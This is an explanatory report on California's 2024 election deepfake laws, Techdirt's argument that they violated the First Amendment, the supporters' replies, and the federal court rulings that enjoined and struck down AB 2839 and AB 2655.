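# Techdirt on California's election deepfake laws and other state AI bills

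## What did California's election deepfake laws require, and who is Techdirt?

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed three laws on election deepfakes on September 17, 2024, seven weeks before the presidential election. Deepfakes are realistic audio, images or video, digitally made or altered, that show something that did not happen. Assembly Bill (AB) 2839 let people sue those who spread certain deceptive election media. AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove or label such media, and AB 2355 required political committees to disclose AI-made material in their advertisements. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology policy blog Techdirt, immediately argued that AB 2839 and AB 2655 violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Federal courts later blocked or struck down both laws.

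Much of the quarrel was about a video made in July 2024 by Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as Mr Reagan. He took the visuals of Kamala Harris's campaign launch advertisement and replaced the narration with an AI clone of her voice. The fake narration describes Harris as a "diversity hire" who got the nomination because Joe Biden "finally exposed his senility at the debate". Kohls labelled the video a parody. Elon Musk, the owner of X, reposted it with the words "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji, without saying it was a parody. His post drew 130 million views by X's count, according to ABC News' *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*, and he made clear only two days later that the video was satire. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, told reporters he thought most people would not believe the voice was Harris's, but Rob Weissman of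 the advocacy group Public Citizen thought most would.

In July, Governor Newsom wrote that "Manipulating a voice in an 'ad' like this one should be illegal" and promised to sign a bill within weeks, according to Fox Business' *Newsom signs election 'deepfake' ban, Musk claps back resharing AI-altered video*. After the signing, Newsom pointed to Musk's repost again and wrote that he had "just signed a bill to make this illegal", in a post that the Washington Examiner reproduced. Musk shared the video once more and accused the governor of outlawing parody. Kohls challenged AB 2839 and AB 2655 in court, as Nguyễn (2024) reported in *2 of California's 3 new deepfake laws are being challenged in court*.

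### AB 2839: suing the people who spread the media

A 2019 California law already made it illegal to distribute deceptive audio or video of a candidate within 60 days of an election with the intent to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive voters, unless the media carried a disclosure. The candidate shown could sue. AB 2839 went further than the 2019 law by covering a longer period and more subjects, letting more people sue, and not requiring proof of intent to injure or deceive. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs anti-deepfake laws* (Meyer, 2024) reports that twenty other states had election deepfake laws of varying strength by the time of the signing.

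The core rule in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024) barred any "person, committee, or other entity" from knowingly and "with malice" distributing an advertisement or other election communication containing materially deceptive content. Materially deceptive content meant audio or visual media, intentionally created or modified by digital means, that a reasonable person would wrongly take for an authentic record. Minor edits, such as brightness changes and noise removal, did not count. Election communications included any general or public communication, including one on the internet, about a candidate, a ballot measure, voting or the count, so an ordinary user's post could qualify.

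The rule covered four kinds of content:

- a candidate shown in words or actions that were not really the candidate's, if the fake was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects;
- an elections official shown in the same false way in connection with a California election, if the content was reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in the outcome;
- an elected official so shown, if either of those harms was reasonably likely;
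- a voting machine, ballot, voting site or other election equipment portrayed in a materially false way, if the content was reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in the outcome.

A plaintiff did not have to show that anyone changed a vote or that a reputation suffered, only that such harm was "reasonably likely." The malice requirement also narrowed the law less than it might seem, because the legislature defined malice as knowing that the content was false or recklessly disregarding the truth. That definition protected someone who passed on a fake in honest error, but not a satirist, who always knows that the video is fake.

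The prohibition applied for 120 days before any election in California. For content about elections officials and voting equipment, it continued until 60 days after the election, the period in which officials count and certify votes. The bill was an urgency measure, so it took effect when signed. By then, the 120-day period before the November 5 election had already begun in early July.

Any "recipient" of the content could sue, meaning anyone who saw, heard or otherwise perceived it. Goldman (2024), in *Court Enjoins California's Anti-"Political Deepfakes" Law (AB 2839) Because It's Unconstitutional Censorship*, highlights this right of action. A voter in Fresno who scrolled past a fake of a candidate in San Diego could have sued. So could elections officials, and candidates and committees taking part in the election. Plaintiffs could seek an order stopping distribution, damages, or both,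 and the courts had to give these cases priority. But plaintiffs had to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil suits, and a plaintiff who sued for damages and lost had to pay the other side's legal fees.

Several exemptions left liability mainly with the people who made or reshared the media. The law imposed no liability on an "interactive computer service", the federal term that covers sites and apps hosting other people's posts. Broadcasters and websites owed no damages for content they had not created. News publications and news broadcasts could show a deepfake if they made clear it was not authentic, and candidates could publish labeled deepfakes of themselves.

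Satire and parody were exempt too, but only if they carried the label "This ____ has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", with "image", "audio" or "video" in the blank. The label had to be easy to read and at least as large as any other text in the picture, and in a video it had to stay on screen throughout. If a parody advertisement opened with a candidate's name in letters half the height of the screen, the label had to be that large for the whole video. In audio, a speaker had to read the label at the start, at the end and at least every two minutes in between.

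The statute's text does not clearly make Kohls's video illegal, although Newsom's post said it did. A parody that no reasonable person would take for real was not "materially deceptive" and needed no label. The labelling rule applied only to parody that could fool a reasonable person, and Farid and Weissman disagreed about whether the video could. If Weissman was right, Kohls's own notice would not have been enough, because it did not use the wording the statute prescribed. It called the video a parody and acknowledged that "Sound or visuals were significantly edited or digitally generated".

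### AB 2655: duties for platforms

California's AB 2655, the *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024*, applied to social media, video sites, search engines and advertising networks with at least a million California users in the previous twelve months. Its operative sections rely on complaints, so they are somewhat narrower than the duty to "block" deceptive posts described in the bill's opening summary. Platforms had to give California residents an easy way to report content and had to answer each report within 36 hours, stating what action they had taken, if any.

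If reported content met the law's conditions, the platform had to remove it within 72 hours of the report. Much as under AB 2839, the content had to falsely show a candidate, elections official or elected official doing or saying something, and be reasonably likely to harm a candidate or confidence in the result. The platform had to remove it only if it knew that the content met these conditions or recklessly disregarded that fact. After a removal, it also had to use "state-of-the-art techniques" to find and remove identical or substantially similar copies. The removal requirement again covered the 120 days before an election and, for content about elections officials, the 60 days after it.

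Platforms had to label other material with a statement that the image, audio or video "has been manipulated and is not authentic". The labelling period began six months before an election. The requirement covered fakes in the removal categories that were posted too early for removal, as well as deceptive election content outside those categories. For example, AB 2839 allowed a suit against someone who spread a fabricated video of a voting machine switching votes, but AB 2655 only required the platform to label the video.

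AB 2655 exempted satire and parody without requiring a label, so platforms had three days to decide whether a reported post qualified. It also exempted online news publications and broadcasters on terms similar to those in AB 2839. Candidates, elected officials and elections officials who had reported content and were dissatisfied with the outcome could ask a court to order removal, labelling or a proper complaints process. The state attorney general and local prosecutors could do so without having filed a report. Nobody could claim damages, which AB 2839 allowed. The law came into force on January 1, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024 (AB 2655)*, so it did not apply during the 2024 election that had prompted it.

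The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2355* (2024) was a more conventional campaign rule. It required political committees to add the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence" to any advertisement containing realistic AI-generated media, or media that AI had altered enough to give a reasonable person a fundamentally different understanding of it. Cropping and color edits did not require the label. The state's Fair Political Practices Commission enforced the rule.

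### Techdirt, Masnick and the Copia Institute

Masnick started Techdirt in 1997, and it grew into a group blog on technology, law and civil liberties. Techdirt puts its audience at about a million visitors a month. Masnick's company, Floor64, runs both the blog and a think tank, the Copia Institute, whose launch he announced in 2015. Columbia World Projects' *Mike Masnick* notes that he also coined "the Streisand effect" for the way an attempt to suppress something online can draw more attention to it. Musk's reposting of the Kohls video on the day of the signing is a fair example.

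The Copia Institute also files briefs as an outside party in cases about internet law, and it is open about its own stake in them. Techdirt's *Wherein The Copia Institute Tells The Eleventh Circuit That Florida's SB 7072* (2021) explains that, in a case over a Florida law on content moderation, the institute told a federal appeals court that running Techdirt and its comment section depends on strong speech protections. Readers have left more than 1.7 million comments on the site. The institute's stake is relevant when reading its arguments, but it doesn't make them wrong.

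Techdirt has several writers and also publishes guest authors, so the views in a post are those of its author. Techdirt's founder, Masnick, wrote the post on the three California laws. In it, he called AB 2655 and AB 2839 "obviously unconstitutional" and AB 2355 perhaps "slightly more defensible".

### The legal ideas behind the dispute

The First Amendment binds state governments as well as Congress. It protects speech unless the speech falls into one of a few narrow categories, as explained by the Congressional Research Service (2024), which does legal and policy research for Congress. Whether a state may restrict protected speech depends heavily on the kind of restriction.

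A content-based law applies to speech because of its topic or message. A ban on loudspeakers that carry campaign speeches is content-based, but a ban on all loudspeakers after ten at night is not. The Freedom Forum's *First Amendment Glossary* gives another example of a content-based law, a ban on promoting or opposing a candidate.

Courts presume that content-based laws are unconstitutional and apply strict scrutiny to most of them. The government must then show that the restriction promotes a compelling interest and is "the least restrictive means" of doing so, a phrase quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech and Press* (2009). If a city banned election leaflets to keep its streets clean, the ban would fail even if clean streets were a compelling interest, because the city could fine people who litter instead. The ban would also be underinclusive because it would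 still allow takeaway menus, which make the same mess. That would cast doubt on whether litter was the city's real concern.

Defamation and fraud are among the categories of speech without ordinary First Amendment protection. A newspaper defames a dentist if it damages her reputation by falsely reporting that she lost her license for malpractice. A seller who winds back a car's odometer commits fraud if a buyer relies on the reading and loses money. Fraud requires both reliance and actual injury, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California noted in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). Speech does not lose protection just because it is a lie, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against falsely claiming military medals. To defend its rules on deceptive media, California therefore had to either fit them into an existing category such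 as defamation or fraud or show that they survived strict scrutiny.

Labels raise a separate problem, because the First Amendment also protects people from being forced to speak, which lawyers call compelled speech. Courts are sometimes lenient, notably when a business has to disclose factual and uncontroversial information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The First Amendment* (2019). A requirement to list ingredients on a food packet is an easy case. AB 2839's parody label is a much harder one, because it is more like making a comedian announce in large type that a sketch is a joke.

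Challengers can also choose how much of a law to attack. If a town requires a permit for every march, a group denied a permit might argue only that the rule cannot apply to its own march. Or it might bring a facial challenge, arguing that the rule is invalid in general. A facial challenge is harder to win because the court must consider the law's whole range of applications, not just one sympathetic plaintiff, but success can end enforcement against everyone. Kohls brought a facial challenge to AB 2839.

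Section 230, a federal statute from 1996, shields online services from most liability for what their users post. If a commenter on Techdirt libels a neighbor, the neighbor can sue the commenter but generally not Techdirt. A state cannot remove this protection with its own law, because federal law displaces conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. AB 2839 and AB 2355 both contain clauses to avoid conflict with Section 230. AB 2655, the only one of the three laws aimed at platforms, has no such clause. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, argued in an appeal brief that Section 230 expressly preempts that law's requirements to remove and label posts.

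## Why did Techdirt say the laws were unconstitutional, and what did their supporters answer?

Masnick's Techdirt post on the new laws appeared in September 2024, soon after the signing, under the line "from the stop-passing-shit-bills dept". He argued that political speech gets the strongest protection the First Amendment offers. Courts have given states more room to ban false information about where, when and how to vote, but California did not limit its laws to that. AB 2655 exempted broadcasters, newspapers, magazines and satire, and Masnick took those exemptions as proof that the restriction was unnecessary. The satire exemption would also leave judges to decide what counts as satire. Newsom had said publicly that he wanted one particular video gone, which Masnick compared to waving "a giant red flag".

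Like Masnick, several organizations opposed the bills. Turley (2024), in *California Sued Over New Deepfake Law*, lists the American Civil Liberties Union of California, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) and the state's associations of news publishers and broadcasters. The publishers' and broadcasters' associations objected even though the laws largely exempted their members.

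### The supporters' case

Assemblymember Marc Berman, the Democrat who wrote AB 2655, also wrote California's 2019 law on election deepfakes. He said then that voters "have a right to know" when someone has manipulated the media used to sway them, according to Courthouse News' *California Gov. Newsom Signs Deepfake Bill Into Law* (2019). By 2024 he was asking people to imagine a realistic fake of a candidate taking a bribe or boasting about hacking the voting machines. His press release, *Governor Newsom Signs Historic Legislation to Shield Elections from Deceptive Online Deepfakes*, cited deepfakes in elections in Argentina, Slovakia, Taiwan and Bangladesh, and criticized platforms for cutting the teams that deal with such material just as the problem peaked.

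The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), a project of California Common Cause, sponsored AB 2655 and defended the constitutionality of both laws in Common Cause's *First Amendment Notes*. CITED called the laws "narrowly tailored" because the reasonable-person test excluded jokey or cartoonish material, the malice requirement protected people who made honest mistakes, and the time limits confined the rules to the period when disinformation does the most damage. Even realistic parody could still circulate, though AB 2839 required a label. Neither law created a crime, and CITED concluded that only "bad actors" had anything to worry about.

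The State's lawyers later made the same case at greater length in the Attorney General of California's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025), a brief defending AB 2839. They counted eight conditions that a post had to meet before anyone was liable. They also stressed that, close to an election, a voter may have no chance to learn that a video is fake before voting.

This case is stronger than Masnick's post suggests, since he doesn't discuss the malice requirement. But CITED overstated it by describing AB 2839 as prohibiting only deepfakes "intended to deceive". The statute applied based on what the distributor knew, and someone who reposts a fake to expose it also knows that it is fake. Terr raised this problem in *FIRE statement on California's 'deceptive media' law*. The exemption for news outlets did not cover ordinary users. Most suits over such posts would probably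 fail, because the plaintiff would still have to prove that the post was likely to do harm, which is hard if the words "this is fake" appear above the video, but the suits could still be expensive to defend.

The time limits also narrow the laws less than they seem to. In a year with a March primary and a November general election, AB 2839's two 120-day periods alone add up to about eight months. Concern about last-minute fakes justifies a rule for the last week or two before an election far more easily than one for most of the year.

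### Lies about candidates and lies about voting

Both sides relied on *United States v. Alvarez*, the 2012 case about false claims to military medals. Six justices voted to strike down the medals law, but they didn't agree on a single opinion. The lead opinion rejected the idea that falsity alone puts speech outside the First Amendment, but accepted that governments can punish lies tied to particular harms, such as fraud and the impersonation of officials. Even Justice Alito, who dissented, thought it "perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth" in some settings. The judge in the Kohls case quoted that line in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024).

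California's lawyers argued that election deepfakes are among the lies a state can punish. They cited a 2018 decision in which a federal appeals court upheld parts of an Idaho law against using lies to get jobs or records at farms. That court held that the First Amendment does not protect a lie told for material gain. The Attorney General of California argued that a candidate who spreads a fake about an opponent gains votes, and that votes are a material gain. But if votes count, almost any false claim in a stump speech loses its protection, with or without AI.

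The comparison with impersonation is more promising, because a cloned voice is a kind of impersonation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which filed a brief supporting AB 2839, made that comparison. But it conceded that the law "sweeps more broadly" than impersonation laws do, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

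Masnick's exception for lies about voting has good support. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), a case about political clothing at polling places, the Supreme Court said in a footnote that it did not doubt a state's power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. The statement was clear, though it was not part of the ruling. Similarly, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh argued in a 2024 article, which the judge cited, that narrow bans on lies about election procedures might pose fewer problems, but that lies about campaigns and government officials should be immune from liability.

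The supporters' best example was a call that California could have banned with a far narrower law. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. CITED used the call to illustrate AB 2839, and the State's lawyers opened their brief with it. The legislature also worried about a robocall in the governor's voice sending people to the wrong voting site, but AB 2839 had no rule about false voting sites or dates. It would have covered such a robocall only if the call was also likely to hurt a candidate or undermine confidence in the result.

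Older laws also covered some of this conduct. A grand jury had indicted the consultant behind the Biden call by May 2024, and UnHerd noted that prosecutors had already used federal law against people behind another robocall scheme.

The State had a stronger reply that Masnick did not consider. Because Kohls brought a facial challenge, he had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones, and one silly video could not show that. The State's lawyers listed uses of AB 2839 that had nothing to do with parody: defamatory fakes, frauds on voters and deepfakes from abroad. Protect Democracy (2024), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting neither side, also urged the court to look beyond Kohls. The strength of this reply depends on what else the law covered. Defamatory fakes are unprotected anyway, but AB 2839 also covered all realistic fakes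 that hurt a candidate's chances without meeting the tests for defamation or fraud, and the dispute is over those.

### Were the exemptions a sign of bad faith?

Masnick's argument that AB 2655 was underinclusive is weaker than he made it sound. The law exempted television, newspapers and magazines only if they made clear that the material was not authentic, but he described the exemption as if they could publish deepfakes freely. A news bulletin that shows a fake bribery video and calls it fake does not cause the harm that worried the legislature, so exempting it does not cast doubt on the law's purpose.

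The objection is stronger when it compares deepfakes with lies told in other forms. The State's lawyers defended AB 2839 by pointing out that it did not cover blog posts or letters to the editor. So a fabricated video of a candidate taking a bribe could lead to a lawsuit under the act, but a fabricated written account of the same bribe could not. To justify the difference, the State needed to show that deepfakes mislead voters more than ordinary lies do. Its lawyers argued that a candidate's own words and actions matter most to voters. That is plausible, but John Ayers, a health-data researcher at UC San Diego and the plaintiffs' expert, cited a 2025 study by Barari and colleagues that found deepfakes no more persuasive or deceptive than traditional media. No court tested the point for AB 2655, because the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled against that law on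 Section 230 grounds, as its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) records.

Masnick also predicted that everyone would claim to be joking, and said judges shouldn't be deciding what is satire. Judges already make similar decisions in defamation cases, where they ask whether a reasonable reader would take a joke as a statement of fact, and in copyright cases, where they ask whether a work is a parody. California's Attorney General gave clear examples of material that AB 2839 didn't cover, including Donald Trump's face on Superman's body and Newsom taking the first step on the moon. Under AB 2839, a realistic fake needed the label, whatever its maker claimed.

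The more serious worry is who can sue over a deepfake and who has to make the first decision about it. R Street, a free-market think tank, agreed with Masnick about strict scrutiny and about leaving parody to judges in *New California 'deep-fake' laws threaten political speech* (2024). It added that letting any recipient sue would invite "political gamesmanship" between campaigns. Under AB 2655, platforms had to make the first decision within 72 hours. In *FIRE statement on California's Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act*, Terr expected platforms to remove too much to avoid lawsuits, as he said they already do with copyright complaints. FIRE also argued that the law interfered with platforms' own First Amendment right to choose what they host. Masnick made neither point in his post, though both seem stronger than his complaint about judges.

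Newsom's post is awkward for the State but does not decide the constitutional question, because the legislature wrote the law and a governor can misdescribe it. The post did hurt the State's defense, because the governor had already singled out a parody as something he had just made illegal when California's lawyers assured the court that AB 2839 generally left parody alone.

### Labels as a milder remedy

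R Street distinguished labels from bans, and counted 16 other states with labelling rules like California's 2019 law. The Campaign Legal Center (2025), an election law group that supported AB 2839, thought that voters' interest in being informed justified both disclaimers and a ban on fraudulent AI election advertisements.

The State's best argument for labels was that Musk reposted Kohls's video without its parody notice, whereas a label inside the picture would have stayed with the video. The State's lawyers added that a label hardly spoils a parody, because parody only works if the audience gets the joke. That is doubtful, since plenty of satire depends on a moment of uncertainty. Musk's repost supports requiring some label, but not the one California chose. Kohls complained that the required text would fill his entire screen, and a small caption in a corner would have solved the reposting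 problem.

Masnick called AB 2355, the disclosure rule for campaign advertisements, "kinda meaningless" because editing software increasingly uses AI to fix lighting or adjust clouds. He seems to have missed the statute's exception for routine edits, but his point still holds for images that AI generates from scratch. A campaign that used a realistic AI picture of a wheat field would need the same disclosure as one that faked an opponent's confession, and voters may learn to ignore a disclosure that appears on both.

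### Could the parody exemption have kept Kohls out of court?

Masnick thought Newsom's boasting had deprived the State of an easy win. If the governor had kept quiet, he wrote, Attorney General Rob Bonta could have argued that Kohls lacked standing. A plaintiff has standing only if the law injures him or poses a real threat to him, and Masnick reasoned that this law could not threaten Kohls because it exempted parody.

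That is mistaken for AB 2839, because Kohls's video lacked the required label. Newsom's spokesperson similarly said that the word "parody" should be on the actual video, which suggests that the law did threaten Kohls. Slashdot's *Creator of Kamala Harris Parody Video Sues California Over Election 'Deepfake' Ban* excerpts the Politico report containing the remark.

Bonta's office could have argued instead that the video needed no label because no reasonable person would believe it. But any viewer who disagreed could have sued Kohls, and Weissman's view that most people would be fooled suggests that this was a real risk. The judge noted that the State's lawyers did not dispute Kohls's standing, and the table of contents of the Attorney General of California's *Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2024) lists no argument about it. Masnick's reasoning fits AB 2655 better,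 because that law exempted parody without requiring a label. But AB 2655 placed its duties on platforms, so Kohls's standing to challenge it raised a different question.

### Can a correction arrive before the vote?

The critics preferred counterspeech as a remedy, and it has worked before. When a doctored video made House Speaker Nancy Pelosi look drunk in 2019, the *Washington Post* and others debunked it. *Election Integrity and the First Amendment*, a law review article, recounts that California's news publishers used this example against Berman's first bill. But the video appeared well over a year before the next general election. Justice Brandeis's classic defense of counterspeech, in *Whitney v. California* (1927), begins with the condition "If there be time", and there may not be time to rebut a convincing fake released the night before a vote.

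Protect Democracy pointed to Slovakia, where a late deepfake disrupted the 2023 national election and possibly affected the outcome, though it is very hard to know what changed people's votes. California's expert, R. Michael Alvarez (not the Alvarez of the medals case), said deepfakes are "sticky", meaning they keep influencing people who know they are fake. He also noted that they spread through encrypted messages and private groups, where officials can't see them to correct them.

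Ayers disputed most of this in *Declaration of John W. Ayers*, filed for the plaintiffs in 2025. His main evidence was Community Notes, the X feature that lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. Renault and colleagues (2024) examined about 285,000 notes and found that a note cut reposting by roughly half and made the author 80% more likely to delete the post. In an experiment with 1,810 Americans, Drolsbach and colleagues (2024) found that people trusted explanatory notes more than bare warning flags.

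Ayers also reviewed the three deepfake studies that the State's expert had cited, one of which was the study by Barari and colleagues. Dobber and colleagues (2020) showed people a deepfake of a Dutch Christian politician joking about the crucifixion and found only a modest effect on opinions of him. By Ayers's account, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) found that their deepfake did not deceive participants. Ayers concluded that the "sticky" claim was extrapolated from other kinds of misinformation. Mchangama (2024), a free-speech scholar, likewise thought that exaggerated fears had led to the laws.

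Ayers's criticism of the State's evidence is persuasive, but his case for counterspeech has a gap where the supporters' argument is strongest. A note can halve reposting only after it appears, and Renault and colleagues warned that notes may come too slowly to reduce a misleading post's overall spread by much. Nobody can attach a note to a robocall. None of these studies followed a convincing fake released just before an election.

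But California's laws would not have done much better on that timetable. Under AB 2655's 72-hour deadline, a fake posted on the Sunday before a Tuesday election could lawfully stay up until Wednesday. Under AB 2839, a voter or candidate had to find a lawyer and persuade a judge, which takes time even when courts give the case priority. The threat of damages might have deterred a campaign consultant in Sacramento, but probably not a foreign intelligence service. Both sides have little evidence, so the burden of proof matters a great deal, and strict scrutiny puts it on the State.

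## What did the courts decide, and how far did they agree with Techdirt?

Kohls sued California's Attorney General and Secretary of State on September 17, 2024, the day Newsom signed the bills. He asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the State from enforcing AB 2839 while the case went on. On October 2, John Mendez, a senior federal judge in Sacramento, granted most of the request without a hearing. AB 2839 had been in force for fifteen days, and the election was five weeks away.

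The satirical site The Babylon Bee and the humorist Kelly Chang Rickert also sued over AB 2839 on September 30, according to the *Stipulation* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. X and the video site Rumble sued over AB 2655. The Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) reported that Mendez ended up with four cases about the two laws. He ruled on both laws in August 2025.

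### The injunction of October 2024

The State argued that AB 2839 punished only harmful lies, much as defamation law does. Mendez rejected the comparison in his order for the US District Court for the Eastern District of California. He wrote that AB 2839 required no actual harm and covered a candidate's "electoral prospects" as well as reputation. A fake video of a candidate in cattle country praising a vegan diet would not be defamatory, but AB 2839 could still cover it if it was likely to lose the candidate votes.

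*Alvarez*, the medals case, did not help the State either. Mendez read its exceptions as covering only harms the law already recognized, and he did not count damage to "electoral integrity" among them.

Parts of the order are less precise, though the slips don't undermine Mendez's main point about defamation. He suggested that AI-generated figures for voter turnout might break the law, but the statute covered fakes of candidates, officials and voting equipment, and a chart of turnout shows none of those. He wrote that all deepfakes were "automatically subject to civil liability", but the statute also required malice and likely harm. He also cited *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) for the idea that the Constitution protects even deliberate lies about the government. That is true of the government as an institution, but the same decision allows an official to sue over a knowing lie that damages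 his own reputation.

Mendez found the law content-based, so he applied strict scrutiny. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections but thought it had less restrictive tools, mainly counterspeech and existing claims for defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement. He quoted Justice Brandeis's line on counterspeech but did not address the supporters' best argument, that there might not be time for counterspeech before a vote.

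Mendez rejected the parody label separately, as compelled speech. He accepted Kohls's complaint about its size and held that it would drown out the joke. He found that it failed even the more lenient tests the State proposed. But he wrote that labelling rules could survive "if narrowly tailored enough", and he left in force the requirement for a spoken disclosure on audio-only fakes. Neither side had explicitly raised that provision, but Mendez found it reasonable on its face and severed it from the rest.

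### Masnick's account of the order

Masnick was delighted with the order. In Techdirt's *Court Quickly Rejects California's Deepfake Law As Blatantly Unconstitutional*, he called it "good, clean, and clear" and wrote that the law and strict scrutiny were "in different zip codes". Most of the post quotes Mendez at length, so readers got a fair picture of the main reasoning. Masnick was also struck that the judge had said "point blank" that the law was unconstitutional, because judges at this stage usually say only that a law is likely unconstitutional. Mendez was that blunt in his introduction, but his formal finding was that Kohls was likely to succeed.

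The post got the ruling on labels wrong. Masnick wrote that the court had found the "compelled disclosure" of manipulated images unconstitutional, but he mentioned neither the surviving audio rule nor the remark that a narrower label might pass. A commenter, Arianity, pointed out both omissions. They matter because labels were the obvious next thing for a legislature to try, and someone who knew the case only from Masnick's post would have thought the judge had ruled out mandatory labels altogether.

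The law professor Eric Goldman read the same order more closely. He noted the audio exception and the hint about labels, and warned readers not to get too invested before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled. He also thought AB 2655, which Masnick mentioned only in a footnote about timing, had many of the same First Amendment defects as AB 2839. He added that Section 230 should preempt AB 2655 because the law made platforms responsible for what their users posted. In his view, this was true even though AB 2655 allowed only court orders and no damages, since Section 230 bars any remedy based on other people's content. Ten months later, a court struck down AB 2655 on Section 230 grounds.

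### How AB 2655 fell

Mendez ruled on AB 2655 from the bench on August 5, 2025. *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), filed in the later appeal, quotes the ruling at length, though it is a party's document. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, Section 230 blocks a state-law claim if the defendant provides an interactive computer service, the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and someone else supplied the content. Nobody disputed the first or last condition for X and Rumble, so the outcome depended on whether AB 2655 treated them as publishers.

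Mendez held that Section 230 preempted all three of the law's duties. Deciding whether to take down a post is what a publisher does, like an editor deciding whether to run a reader's letter, so penalizing a platform for leaving the post up treats it as the post's publisher. Adding a label resembles editing the letter. The third duty, running a complaints system, depended on the other two.

Mendez's first reason for striking the complaints system is enough on its own, and his second is harder to follow. Another part of Section 230 protects services that provide technical means for restricting access to objectionable material. Mendez reasoned that a complaints system is such a tool, and that AB 2655 exposed platforms to lawsuits if the State found the tool inadequate. But that provision seems meant to shield companies that offer filters, and AB 2655 penalized them for failing to offer one.

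He also thought compliance would be nearly impossible. The law covered at least 866 candidates in the 2026 elections and, because it did not define "elected official", might also cover several hundred thousand officials across the country. A platform with 72 hours to act cannot know what each of them has really said.

The August 20 judgment stopped the State from enforcing AB 2655 against only X and Rumble. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California expressly left their other claims undecided, including those under the First Amendment. Kohls, the Bee and Rickert then made a deal with the State, set out in the court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025). The State agreed not to enforce the law against any interactive computer service, such as Facebook, Instagram or YouTube, and the judge postponed the constitutional questions. The deal ends if an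 appeals court vacates the judgment.

AB 2655 cannot be enforced for now, and no court has decided whether Masnick was right to call it an obvious First Amendment violation. A preempted state law is arguably unconstitutional in a sense, because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. But Congress could fix that problem by amending Section 230, whereas it could not fix a First Amendment violation.

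### California's appeal

California appealed on September 19, 2025. It mainly argues that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers because it gives them no editorial choice, only a duty to remove or label any reported post that meets the law's definition. X Corp. replies that Section 230 forbids the state from taking that choice away. X's argument seems stronger, because a law that ordered newspapers to drop certain readers' letters would still treat them as publishers, even though it left them no choice.

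Platforms would still have to make many decisions themselves. X's brief describes a five-second clip, posted by Harris's campaign account, in which JD Vance responds to the charge that Republicans are anti-union by saying "sometimes the shoe fits". The clip stops just before he adds that it doesn't fit him or Donald Trump. Every word is real, but the cut changes the meaning, and it isn't clear whether the result is a false "record" under the statute. Under AB 2655, a platform could be sued for wrongly leaving such a clip up but would face no penalty for wrongly removing it, so the safe choice would be to remove it.

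The State's other two arguments look weaker. It contends that AB 2655 does not make platforms monitor their users, but the law required platforms to search for copies after a removal. It also contends that the law imposes only a general duty to obey the law, but on that reasoning a state could avoid Section 230 by writing any demand into a statute. The Ninth Circuit has allowed some claims despite Section 230, including one against an app that broke its own promise to reveal bullies' identities, but California is not trying to hold X to a promise.

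The appeal could still produce the First Amendment ruling that Mendez avoided. In its *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), Alliance Defending Freedom, the conservative legal group that represents several of the challengers, asks the court to hold in the alternative that AB 2655 violates free speech. X joins that request. Outside groups also filed briefs, among them the free-speech organizations FIRE and TechFreedom, which submitted their *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) on March 18. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. The appeal concerns only AB 2655, so it will not revive AB 2839.

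### The final ruling on AB 2839

Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839 on August 29, 2025 by summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial. His opinion is more careful than the 2024 order and goes further.

In the new opinion, Mendez found that the law discriminated by viewpoint as well as by content, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate and ignored fakes that helped one. A fabricated video of a candidate pulling a child from a river was lawful, but one of the candidate kicking a dog was not. The State had argued that a law with many valid uses should survive a facial challenge. Mendez answered that viewpoint discrimination invalidates every use of a law, including those that would otherwise be valid. This is open to dispute, since defamation law also punishes only false statements that do damage, and nobody thinks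 that makes it invalid. But Mendez's opinion does not depend on the viewpoint finding, because he also found that the law's invalid uses would regularly outweigh its valid ones.

The judge repeated that AB 2839, unlike defamation and fraud law, required no actual injury. But he thought the biggest difference was the number of people who could sue. Only the person defamed can sue for defamation, whereas AB 2839, in his words, let almost anyone "act as a censorship czar". R Street had warned of this in 2024, but Masnick had not.

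The State won one part of the argument. Relying on its expert, R. Michael Alvarez, Mendez found that political deepfakes can influence voters and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. It lost on the means. He named several narrower options:

- a ban on false speech that actually interferes with voters, coerces them or intimidates them;
- a ban on demonstrably false statements about when, where and how to vote;
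- a right to sue only for candidates whom unprotected false speech has actually harmed;
- fact-checking, counterspeech and public education about AI, which the State could pay for itself.

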